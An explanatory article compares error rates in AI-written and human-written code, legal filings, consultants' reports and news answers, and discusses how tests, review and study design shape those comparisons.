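# The reliability of AI-generated work, and how well people understand work that passes its tests

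## What it means for work to be correct, tested and understood

AI-generated work is the code, text and analysis that an AI system produces on request. Code is the text of a program, the instructions that a computer carries out. Most of the vocabulary for judging AI-generated work comes from programming, and nearly all of it also applies to work such as a contract summary or a sales forecast. The reliability of a piece of work is how often it does what people need it to do, over the cases that will come up in use. A payroll program that miscalculates only salaries above a billion dollars has a fault, but it is perfectly reliable for almost any employer.

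### The basic terms

A specification is a statement of what the work should do. Part of it may be written down, and the rest is usually what the person who asked for the work intends. A check is any procedure that can reject the work, such as a colleague's review, an accountant's recalculation of a total, or a proof checker (a program that verifies a mathematical argument step by step).

The most common automatic check in programming is the test suite, which runs a program on example inputs and compares its results with the expected results. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of those expected results: an existing test, a new test written from the requirement, a reference version of the program, or a reviewer's judgment. Any of these can be mistaken, and running more tests does not correct a wrong expected result.

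A defect is a fault in the work itself, whether or not it has caused harm. An incident is a failure that users or operators notice once the work is in use. On 29 February 2012, a defect in Microsoft's cloud service, Windows Azure, caused an incident. A component on its servers created security certificates valid for one year, and it calculated the expiry date by adding one to the current year. The defect was already in the code on 28 February, but it caused no harm because the calculation works on every date except leap day. On leap day it gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the component could not create the certificate and shut down. After three failed starts, the management software classed the server as broken hardware and moved its load to other servers, where the same failure recurred. Microsoft eventually disabled its customers' management functions worldwide, which it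 had never done before.

Programmers who work together keep one main version of their code. To change it, a programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change shown as the lines to remove and add (a "diff") for others to review. If the reviewers accept the change, they merge it into the main version. If it causes trouble later, they can revert it, which means undoing the merge.

### From a request to a merged change

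A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little human input. Suppose a visitor to a family-history website complains that it shows the wrong weekday for a birth in January 1900, and a developer passes the complaint to an agent. The agent searches the project's files for the code that handles dates, edits it and runs the test suite. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to make another edit, and it repeats this until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on its steps. Some agents first write a new test that fails on the old code, so that a later pass shows that the reported error no longer occurs.

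The agent then opens a pull request with a short description. The project's servers usually run the tests again, a reviewer reads the diff, and someone merges it or sends it back.

Tests steer the agent while it works and also serve as evidence that the result is good. Wu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record which tests influenced the choice of a change and which evidence they gathered only afterwards. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) begins with a reviewer looking at a compact diff after the agent has finished and the tests pass. The reviewer may still not know whether a second run would give the same result, whether the tests exercised the behavior in question, or whether the diff shows the riskiest decisions.

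### Three properties that come apart

Work can pass one set of checks and fail another. Researchers on automatic program repair call a change "plausible" if it passes a given test suite, and "correct" only if the program then does what its specification requires on every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody tried. Someone understands a piece of work if they can explain it, predict what it will do in a new case, repair it and change it. Understanding is a property of people, so it can be lost while the code stays the same, for example when the person who had it retires. Cognitive debt is the gap between the understanding people have of a system and the understanding they need to work on it.

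Work can pass its tests and still be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. This happened in the second phase of the Azure outage. Seven clusters, each of about a thousand servers, were partway through an update when the leap-day failure hit, and the engineers decided to return them to an older version with the date fault repaired. They tested the package for this version on one server. The virtual machines on it (the simulated computers that customers rent) started and looked healthy, so the engineers skipped the usual gradual rollout. But the package contained a networking component written for the newer version, and the test had not covered networking. When the engineers sent the package to all seven clusters, every virtual machine on them lost its connection, including those that had been working.

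Work can also be wrong but well understood. Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the error to Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet program, where the assumption made dates easier to handle. Microsoft copied it so that people could move worksheets between the two programs. Microsoft understands the error and has decided to keep it, because fixing it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, while leaving it produces wrong weekdays only for dates before 1 March 1900.

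Correct work sometimes fails a test because the test is faulty. For example, a specification might require a program to refuse negative years, while the test checks for the exact message "Year must be positive". A program that refuses them with "Year cannot be negative" meets the specification but fails the test.

Old banking systems are the standard example of human work that few people still understand, though decades of use suggest that it runs correctly. Many of these systems are written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. A banking specialist at the consultancy Accenture told Fortune (2023) that the core systems of the vast majority of major banks rely on COBOL. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) reports that the Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs in use in 2012, some 343 million lines, and that many companies do not know exactly how their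 systems run. This is only partly because programmers have retired. In early COBOL, any part of a program could alter any variable (a named, stored value), so a programmer could not safely work out what a passage did by reading it alone. Programmers learned the business rules by interviewing office staff decades ago, and the code is now the main record of many of those rules. Firstpost reported in 2017 that IBM had bought EzSource, a company that helped programmers figure out how old COBOL programs work.

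Howard (2026), in *The Last Person Who Knows Why*, separates knowing how a program works from knowing why it works that way. He imagines a payroll system with a forty-year-old exception that calculates overtime differently for a small group of employees during one pay period near the end of the year. A labor agreement or a court order might have required the exception, or it might compensate for a bug from 1987. A competent programmer can trace the calculation exactly and still not know the reason for it. Tests that compare a replacement system with the old one can confirm that it reproduces the exception, but not that the exception was ever right. Once nobody knows what the institution intended, part of the specification is lost, and "correct" can only mean that the new system does what the old one did.

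### A leap-year function

A function is a named piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result. The one below takes a year and should return true if it is a leap year. The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so the second line returns true exactly when the year divides evenly by 4.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The specification is the Gregorian calendar, the modern civil calendar. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 1600 and 2000 are leap years, but 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are not. The test suite's three cases are 2023, 2024 and 2000.

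| Year | Gregorian rule | What the function returns | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | false | false | yes |
| 2024 | true | true | yes |
| 2000 | true | true | yes |
| 1900 | false | true | no |

The function passes all three tests but is wrong for 1900. It would give that year 366 days, so any age or interval spanning the end of February 1900 would be a day too long.

Whoever wrote the tests may well have included 2000 because they remembered that century years are special. But 2000 is divisible by 400, so it is a leap year under both the full rule and the short one, and testing it cannot reveal the fault. Only three years in every 400 expose it, so testing three years picked at random would catch it about 2% of the time. Someone who has the full rule in mind can catch it by testing 1900 alone.

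The code's author may have learned at school that leap years come every four years and never seen that rule fail, because there are no exceptions between 1901 and 2099. If the author is a coding agent, it stops when the three tests pass, and nothing in their output shows that a fourth case exists. If the agent also wrote the tests, even a test for 1900 might be useless, because an agent working from the four-year rule would write "true" as the expected result. Wu and colleagues warn more generally that a new test can cover more behavior and still be based on the same misreading that produced the faulty code.

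A later reader can understand the code completely and still miss the fault. The function is one line long, and the reader can predict its output for any year. To find the error, they would have to compare that output with the calendar, and a passing test labeled 2000 suggests that somebody already did. A more careful reader may notice that the function gets 1900 wrong but, knowing that Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, assume the error was a deliberate choice made for compatibility. Without a note from the author, they cannot tell whether it was deliberate.

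Whether the function has a defect at all depends on the specification. The Julian calendar, which Julius Caesar introduced in 46 B.C., has a leap year every fourth year without exception, and for that calendar the function is correct. It is also correct if the specification covers only the years 1901 to 2099. Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year* notes that versions of Excel before Excel 97 handled only 1900 to 2078, so that 1900 was the single year in their range where the century exception applied. An appointment calendar could use the one-line function for the rest of this century without an error. If a programmer copies it into the family-history site, the same line gives wrong answers. The repair is short:

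```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

### Human work as a baseline

People made the Lotus shortcut, the Azure certificate fault and the untested networking package before coding agents existed. Human-only work also contains errors, so we still need evidence that work is correct even when we know a person wrote it. An error rate for AI work therefore means little without a human error rate for the same task, with the same time and checking.

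The task comes first because teams do not assign work at random. If they give agents the small, well-described jobs and keep the unclear ones for senior staff, the agents will look better than they are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI systems with people, calls for giving both the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools. It also calls for a broad sample of adults rather than a handful of specialists.

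Time matters because people under pressure skip checks, as the Azure engineers did that night. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill at designing research experiments, gives its human experts the same computing and clock-time budgets as the AI systems. The clock-time budget excludes the 4 to 16 hours that the organizers paid each expert to spend reading up on the field beforehand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for evaluators to report how much time the human participants were allowed, how much they used, and any important differences between their test and the AI system's.

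"Human" also needs a definition. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build an AI agent for a simulated business user, the human baseline comes from people who had a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI system to write the code but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Its standard is the best human attempt on each task, so a system could fall short of it and still do better than the typical expert.

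A fair comparison also has to check AI and human work equally. *AppSci-Bench* does this by putting both through the same evaluation procedure, but ordinary company records seldom meet that condition. Suppose an agent and a human team each produce 100 changes, and each set contains 20 defects. Reviewers distrust the agent and catch 16 of its defects, but they check their colleagues' changes less carefully and catch only 8. The review records then show twice as many defects in the AI work, even though the two sets were equally good. After release, 4 defects remain in the AI changes and 12 in the human ones, so the agent's changes will probably cause fewer incidents and look better by that measure.

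## How often AI-written code is wrong, compared with human code

Published comparisons of AI-written and human code contradict each other. One finds 1.7 times as many problems in the AI code, while others find about as many or slightly fewer. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different things as problems. Some counted issues flagged by reviewers and scanning tools, some counted entries in a company's records, and some counted changes that people later undid or repaired.

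### Problems that reviewers and scanning tools flag

The broadest count, in CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), includes everything a reviewer might object to. The company compared 470 pull requests from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found signs of an AI co-author in 320 and assumed that people alone had written the other 150. The AI pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the human ones.

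An "issue" can be anything from a wrong calculation to a badly named variable. The largest gap was in readability, where AI pull requests had more than three times as many issues as human ones. Formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. Logic and correctness errors, which matter more to users, were 75% more common. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool and ends its announcement by inviting readers to try it. It does not name any models in the announcement, and it admits that it could not confirm who wrote the "human" pull requests. If some of them contained AI code, the true gap is probably wider than reported.

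Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, avoided the authorship problem by generating the AI code themselves. They collected functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects, took out the short descriptions that programmers often write at the top of functions, and had ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder write code from them. This gave them more than 500,000 human and AI samples in Python and Java. To find defects, they used static analysis tools, which check code against a list of rules without running it. They left out rules about style and applied 350 rules to the Python code and 226 to the Java code. The AI code had about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human code in Python and about 22,000 more in Java.

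Nobody ran this code, so "defective" means only that it broke a rule. One of the Java rules flags functions with too many branches, which may still work correctly. The tools can also miss real errors. For example, they would find nothing wrong with the one-line leap-year function, because the code is tidy even though it gives the wrong answer for some years.

Defect totals can also depend heavily on one type of warning. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses the same design and adds a third language, C. In Python, an OpenAI model had the fewest defects of the four "authors" (185,110), well below the human total. But much of the human total comes from a single type of warning, and excluding it lowers the total to roughly 227,000. The model's advantage over people is therefore large or modest depending on how seriously one takes that warning.

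### Defects in a company's records

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, used the internal development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. They compared the change in defects after adoption with the change over the same period where the assistant had not been adopted. This difference-in-differences design keeps a company-wide change, such as a rushed release, from being mistaken for an effect of the tool.

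Adopting an AI coding assistant brought no statistically significant reduction in defect density (the number of defects for a given amount of code), and the defects that did occur were more severe. Chat, where a programmer asks the assistant questions, was associated with higher defect density, while code completion, where the assistant finishes what the programmer is typing, was associated with lower density. Both uses were associated with more severe defects.

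The difference between chat and completion may come mostly from when programmers use each one, rather than from the quality of the AI's output. A programmer who accepts a completion usually knows what they were about to write and can see whether the suggestion matches. The same programmer may turn to chat when stuck, and code written while stuck would probably have more defects with or without an assistant. The comparison over time doesn't remove this selection effect. Still, the defects come from a working company's own logs, so they are better evidence about reliability than static analysis warnings.

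### Security vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Published vulnerability rates for AI-written code vary so much that a single figure means little. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios based on a list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI samples failed security tests, and another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public projects. None of these figures comes with a human rate for the same tasks.

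The lowest figure comes from code that developers obtained in ordinary conversations with GPT models. In a post on a Springer Nature site, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, researchers report that they ran scanners over 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, checked the warnings by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, or about 2% if each snippet is one file. They conclude that the AI code was about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers, but they give no figure for the latter and don't date the models that wrote the snippets.

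Cotroneo and colleagues found the opposite. On average, their AI models produced about 5,000 more vulnerable samples than the human programmers did in Python, and about 18,000 more in Java. Typical weaknesses included passwords written directly into the code and flaws that let an attacker run commands on the machine. An older experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023) also found that, among 47 people doing short security tasks, those with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code.

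Several differences could explain the disagreement. The two larger studies cover different languages. Cotroneo and colleagues also relied on an automatic scanner, whereas researchers in the GPT study sorted real vulnerabilities from minor concerns and false alarms by hand. False alarms skew the comparison if they aren't equally common in human and AI code, and a model that reuses one suspicious-looking pattern could set off the same false alarm thousands of times. The hand-checked rate could also be too low, because many of the GPT snippets were fragments, and a vulnerability is hard to recognize without the rest of the program. The evidence that AI code is less secure is strongest for isolated functions and short exercises, and it doesn't settle whether the same is true of finished programs.

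### Reverts and later bug fixes

Another approach is to track what happens to a change after it is made. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which is a set of edits with a short message. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories, each of which holds one project's code and its full series of commits. They identified commits by AI coding agents from special user accounts, standard phrases in commit messages and tags in authors' names. For three agents, they compared AI commits with human commits in the same projects, using data up to October 2025.

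| Agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug-cause ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

People reverted code from Claude Code and Aider less often than human code, but they reverted code from OpenHands more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that this is because developers use OpenHands more in new projects, where they try things out and discard them. Reverts are also an incomplete record of errors, because developers often fix a small bug and keep the rest of the change.

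The last column is meant to capture those repairs. Nobody records which commit caused a bug, so researchers have to infer it. They usually start with a commit whose message contains a word such as "fix", find the lines it changed, and blame the last earlier commit to touch those lines. Khosravani and Mockus used a coarser method, blaming the last earlier commit to the same file. They then compared the AI-written share of the blamed commits with the AI-written share of all commits in the project.

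Suppose an agent wrote 20% of a project's commits, and people later made 100 bug fixes. If AI commits caused bugs at the average rate, about 20 of those fixes would come directly after an AI commit to the same file. If only 7 do, the ratio is 7/20, or 0.35. All three agents had ratios well below 1, so human bug fixes followed their commits less often than expected by chance.

Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their quality measures, although the result looks like strong evidence for the agents. Between 15% and 46% of the commits from the later period are missing from the archive, so the last recorded commit is often not the real last commit. They checked the coarse method against the line-by-line one on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two agreed in 99% of cases on whether the blame fell on AI or a person. But the coarse method blamed AI in only about seven of those cases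 and the line-by-line method in about four, so a method that always blamed a person would have agreed with the line-by-line one nearly as often.

The ratio could be too low for two other reasons. It counts only bug fixes made by people, so it misses bugs that agents introduced and agents later fixed. And because agents are new, many of their commits are recent, so there has been less time to find the bugs in them.

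Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used the line-by-line method on a smaller sample. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by five agents (Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) with 2,275 merged human ones, all from popular Python projects and none later than November 2025. They identified the agents' work by branch names (branches are separate working copies of the code), user accounts and co-author notes. They divided each project's period of agent use into four parts. In every part, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones contained a commit identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still tiny.

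The software they used to trace bugs is error-prone. In an earlier evaluation by other researchers, only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused the bug, and it found 67% of those that had. Errors on that scale can hide a large difference between human and AI code. If 40 of 1,000 human changes and 80 of 1,000 AI changes caused bugs, the software would find about 27 of the 40 and 54 of the 80. With only 39% of its flags correct, it would also wrongly flag about 126 other changes. If those were split evenly between human and AI code, the totals would be about 90 human changes and 117 AI changes. The AI changes would cause bugs twice as often as the human ones but appear to do so only 30% more often, and a study with a modest sample could miss that difference.

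Some researchers measure how long merged lines last before someone changes them. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that developers eventually modified 28.0% of agent-written lines and 34.5% of human lines when every pull request counts equally. The agents' advantage disappears if a few very large pull requests dominate the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed 854,139 lines in 88 ways to test how much such choices affect the result. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, nearly always lasted about as long as human code or longer. For Devin, which works with less supervision, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people changed its code sooner than human code when each line counted as separate evidence. But one cleanup can rewrite a thousand lines at once. After the researchers allowed for this,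 only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than random labels would produce.

People also change correct code, for example to add a feature, so the reason for a change matters. In a study summarized by Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller followed lines of code from 182 repositories and found that AI-written lines lasted about as long as human-written ones but received bug fixes at 1.49 times the rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the difference in bug-fix rates depended on how they identified bug fixes. At one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no clear excess of follow-up fixes after AI-labeled pull requests, once it accounted for how busy the developers were.

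### What managers report

Companies that sell tools for running and debugging software have published surveys with more alarming results. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Leaders at U.S. technology companies said that AI code looks better than human code at review and that incidents had risen over the past year. A large majority said their organization had had at least one failure tied to AI code in the past six months. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes did for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of bugs. Law, Undo's co-founder and chief technology officer, argues in *Why coding agents aren't delivering the promised gains for engineering* that companies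 should apply AI to debugging as well as to writing code.

These surveys record what managers believe. Managers may be right that incidents are rising, but they rarely know how many incidents the same work would have caused if people had written the code. The share of companies with at least one AI-related failure is also a poor measure of quality, because it grows with the amount of AI code. If one in every thousand AI changes causes a failure, a company that ships 1,600 of them has about an 80% chance of at least one failure. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organizations had had outages caused by AI code. That figure is consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand, but also with a much higher rate at companies that ship fewer AI changes.

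### Easier tasks can make AI look safer

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents in real projects mostly get repetitive, well-structured work. This can bring their overall error rate below that of human programmers, even if agents make more errors on tasks of the same difficulty. In the invented example below, a company's agents and its programmers each make 1,000 changes, but the agents get most of the easy tasks.

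| Task | AI changes | Faulty AI changes | Human changes | Faulty human changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 24 (3%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Hard | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 64 (6.4%) | 1,000 | 124 (12.4%) |

The AI has a higher error rate than the programmers on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall error rate is about half theirs. If the company gave the agents the same mix of work that its programmers have now, and the AI kept its error rate on each kind of task, its agents would make 166 faulty changes per 1,000 (6 easy and 160 hard). Errors would rise as the agents took over more of the work, although a manager who looked only at the bottom row would expect them to fall.

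In real data, the bias could favor either AI or human code. In the repository census, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix words in their messages, against 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Bug fixes can be easy because somebody has already described the problem, but they also involve code that has already failed once. Even for a single agent, the mix of work depends on which data researchers examine. Khosravani and Mockus found that fixes made up 27% of Devin's classified pull requests and 46% of its direct commits.

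Cotroneo and colleagues gave people and AI the same tasks, which makes the comparison fairer, but they couldn't run the resulting code in its original setting. Researchers who follow code in real projects have little control over who gets which task. With small exercises, researchers can both assign the same tasks and run the code. In one such study, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues summarize, Dakhel and colleagues gave Copilot and human programmers the same Python problems, and the humans' solutions were correct more often. Results on such small problems are weak evidence about work inside a large program.

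### Size, filtering and mislabeled authors

CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, and longer changes have more room for errors, so a difference in length alone could produce a gap. In a small sample from the census, 41 OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for 58 human commits in the same projects. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were longer by a similar factor, that would be enough to explain the whole 1.7-fold difference. But CodeRabbit's announcement doesn't give lengths, and AI changes aren't always longer. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than people did, Copilot changed fewer, and the five agents together changed about as many as people.

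The error rate also depends on whether the count includes errors corrected before the code is saved. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the records of a project written entirely by Claude and found that 15 of 105 rounds of code writing (14.3%) contained an error that Claude corrected before saving the code as a commit. Four of those errors were in the program itself, and the rest were in its tests or were failures to update them. Human programmers also correct mistakes before committing, but no one records them, so there is no human rate to compare with 14.3%.

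Reviewers then remove more of the faulty changes. Among the pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, reviewers merged about 77% of the agents' and about 85% of the human ones. AI code could therefore be worse when it arrives and about as good once merged. This would explain some of the disagreement between studies, since many that find no deficit look only at merged code. However, reviewers don't separate good code from faulty code precisely. Peralta and colleagues studied rejected agent pull requests manually and found that only 35.7% were rejected because the agent failed at its task. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that the fixes had introduced new problems, some of them severe. The study had no human comparison, so it shows only that reviewers let faults through, which they also do with human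 code.

Finally, the labels that separate AI-written code from human code are unreliable. Some AI tools leave almost no trace in a project's history. Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any sign of it. Much of the code that researchers count as human may therefore be partly AI-written. Other commits are wrongly credited to agents. In a hand check of the 2025 data, only 75% of the commits that the census had attributed to an agent because of their messages were actually made by one. Mixing the groups makes them look more alike than they are, so a study that finds no difference may have missed a real one.

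### Comparisons with models from 2026

Most of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and may not hold for newer models. Newer models are clearly better at some related tasks. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that success in detecting and repairing vulnerabilities rose from about 50% in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% in September 2025. But finding a fault in existing code is a different task from avoiding one while writing. A study cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* found that newer and larger models wrote code no more secure than older models did.

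No published study appears to compare errors in ordinary program code written by people with those in code written by models released in 2026. The closest is *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026), which compares human-written tests with tests by Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later models. It concludes that the AI tests were not weaker. In one project, Quay, 8 of 214 tests by Opus 4.6 and later models had a critical problem (3.7%), against 24 of 233 by Opus 4.5 and earlier versions (10.3%).

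The researchers left the older models out of the main comparison because the tests those models wrote seemed much worse. That is reasonable for judging current models, but choosing the cutoff after seeing the quality of the tests favors the AI side. Tests are also often short and built on a repeated pattern, so the result may not carry over to the programs they check. Xia and Miller have data on ordinary code up to May 2026, but they put all agents under one label, so their results can't show how the newest models compare with people.

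## How often AI-written documents and analyses are wrong

Legal briefs, consultants' reports and market analyses can't be run and tested like code, so someone has to check them by reading. The reader's chance of finding an error depends heavily on the kind of error.

### What a quick check finds

Some AI-written documents cite court cases, books or statistics that don't exist. People often call these inventions hallucinations, though many writers use that word for any false statement by an AI system. Other documents cite a real source for a claim it doesn't support. For example, a report might cite a survey as proof that most small firms use AI, when the survey covered only firms with more than 500 employees. Some analyses have real sources and correct arithmetic but answer the wrong question.

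Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, includes a case in which the user asked the wrong question. A homeowner named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, an owner must usually have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this requirement on either date. It answered her question but didn't mention a deadline she had no reason to ask about. She would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were long delayed.

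A quick check finds most invented sources. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case by name and number, and if nothing comes up, the case probably doesn't exist. If the source is real but may not support the claim, the checker has to read enough of it to find out. In Anna's case, reading every source would not have been enough, because the missing deadline had no citation to check. Only someone who knew the tax rule and thought about what might go wrong with the sale would have noticed the omission.

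In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) argues that checking whether evidence supports a claim is often the most laborious part of reviewing a scientific paper. The reviewer has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Every reader who wants to verify the argument has to reconstruct it, even though the paper's author has already organized it.

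People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that compared statements in medical journals with the sources cited for them. About 17% of the statements misrepresented the source, and roughly half of those errors were serious. An AI-written review in which 10% of the citations failed to support the text would be poor work, but its citations might still be more accurate than those in the average medical article.

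### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced the largest public record of invented sources, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases cited in filings. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. According to Vaquill, a company that analyzed the database, it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

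eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since then, with no further acceleration between May and October 2026. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much of the growth, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024.

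Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The list therefore misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It also doesn't count the filings that people wrote with AI and got right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Nor can anyone use it to compare AI with human work, because Charlotin doesn't collect fake citations by people who worked without AI. The right human baseline is also unclear, because several of the earliest entries concern people who represented themselves and would have had to do their own legal research without AI.

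The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers in an injury claim against an airline had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, both for the original mistake and for the way they had defended it. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

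Other courts responded differently in the same period. A Maine court dismissed the complaint of a person who had no lawyer and imposed legal fees and costs. An appeal court in Western Australia rejected an appeal that cited fictitious authorities but did not fine the man who brought it, who also had no lawyer. Some courts have since changed their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amended rule that requires people to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

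To prevent invented cases, many legal research tools search a database of real ones before the AI answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a real source that didn't support it, so a tool could have a high rate without inventing any cases. They tested tools from 2024, and some of their questions were deliberately difficult. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the figures don't show whether the tools were worse than a person.

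*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) measured hallucinations in people's work both with and without AI. In this randomized trial, 127 law students completed six legal assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources. AI raised the students' productivity on five of the six assignments. Their work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI, but more with o1-preview. The effect of AI on invented material therefore depended on the tool, even though similar students used both tools and were free to check the results. Because the participants were students and o1-preview is a 2024 model, the trial is weak evidence about experienced lawyers who use current systems.

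OpenAI claims that newer models make far fewer such errors, citing results on Harvey's LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that work with a serious factual mistake, such as a made-up case, gets no credit on the benchmark's main measure. According to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, OpenAI reported 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment for Astra for Law, its version for lawyers, than for Claude Opus 5.5. A 95% reduction could mean one error per assignment instead of twenty, or one in every hundred assignments instead of one in five. Without the underlying counts, and a count for lawyers doing the same assignments, the figure shows only that one model made fewer of these errors than another.

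### Consultants' reports and news answers

In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report to review the computer system it uses to penalize welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in the published version. The first one he noticed was a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. The report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

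The department said that the corrections left the report's substance and recommendations unchanged. But Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had replaced some of the invented references with several real ones each, which suggested to him that the original claims were never based on a particular source. If he is right, the problem went beyond the invented references. A reviewer could confirm that every title in the corrected version exists and still not know whether Deloitte had relied on them.

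The Deloitte case shows that invented sources can get past review by both a large firm and its client. It doesn't establish an error rate, because the report became news only when someone found the errors. Nobody checked a sample of Deloitte's other reports, with or without AI, so the case also doesn't show how AI compares with human consultants.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI answers about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31%. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts, appeared in 20%. For example,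 some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death.

This test repeated and expanded an earlier BBC test, in which journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers. Comparing the two totals is a poor way to measure progress, because the second test included more languages and broadcasters. Both tests predate the models of 2026.

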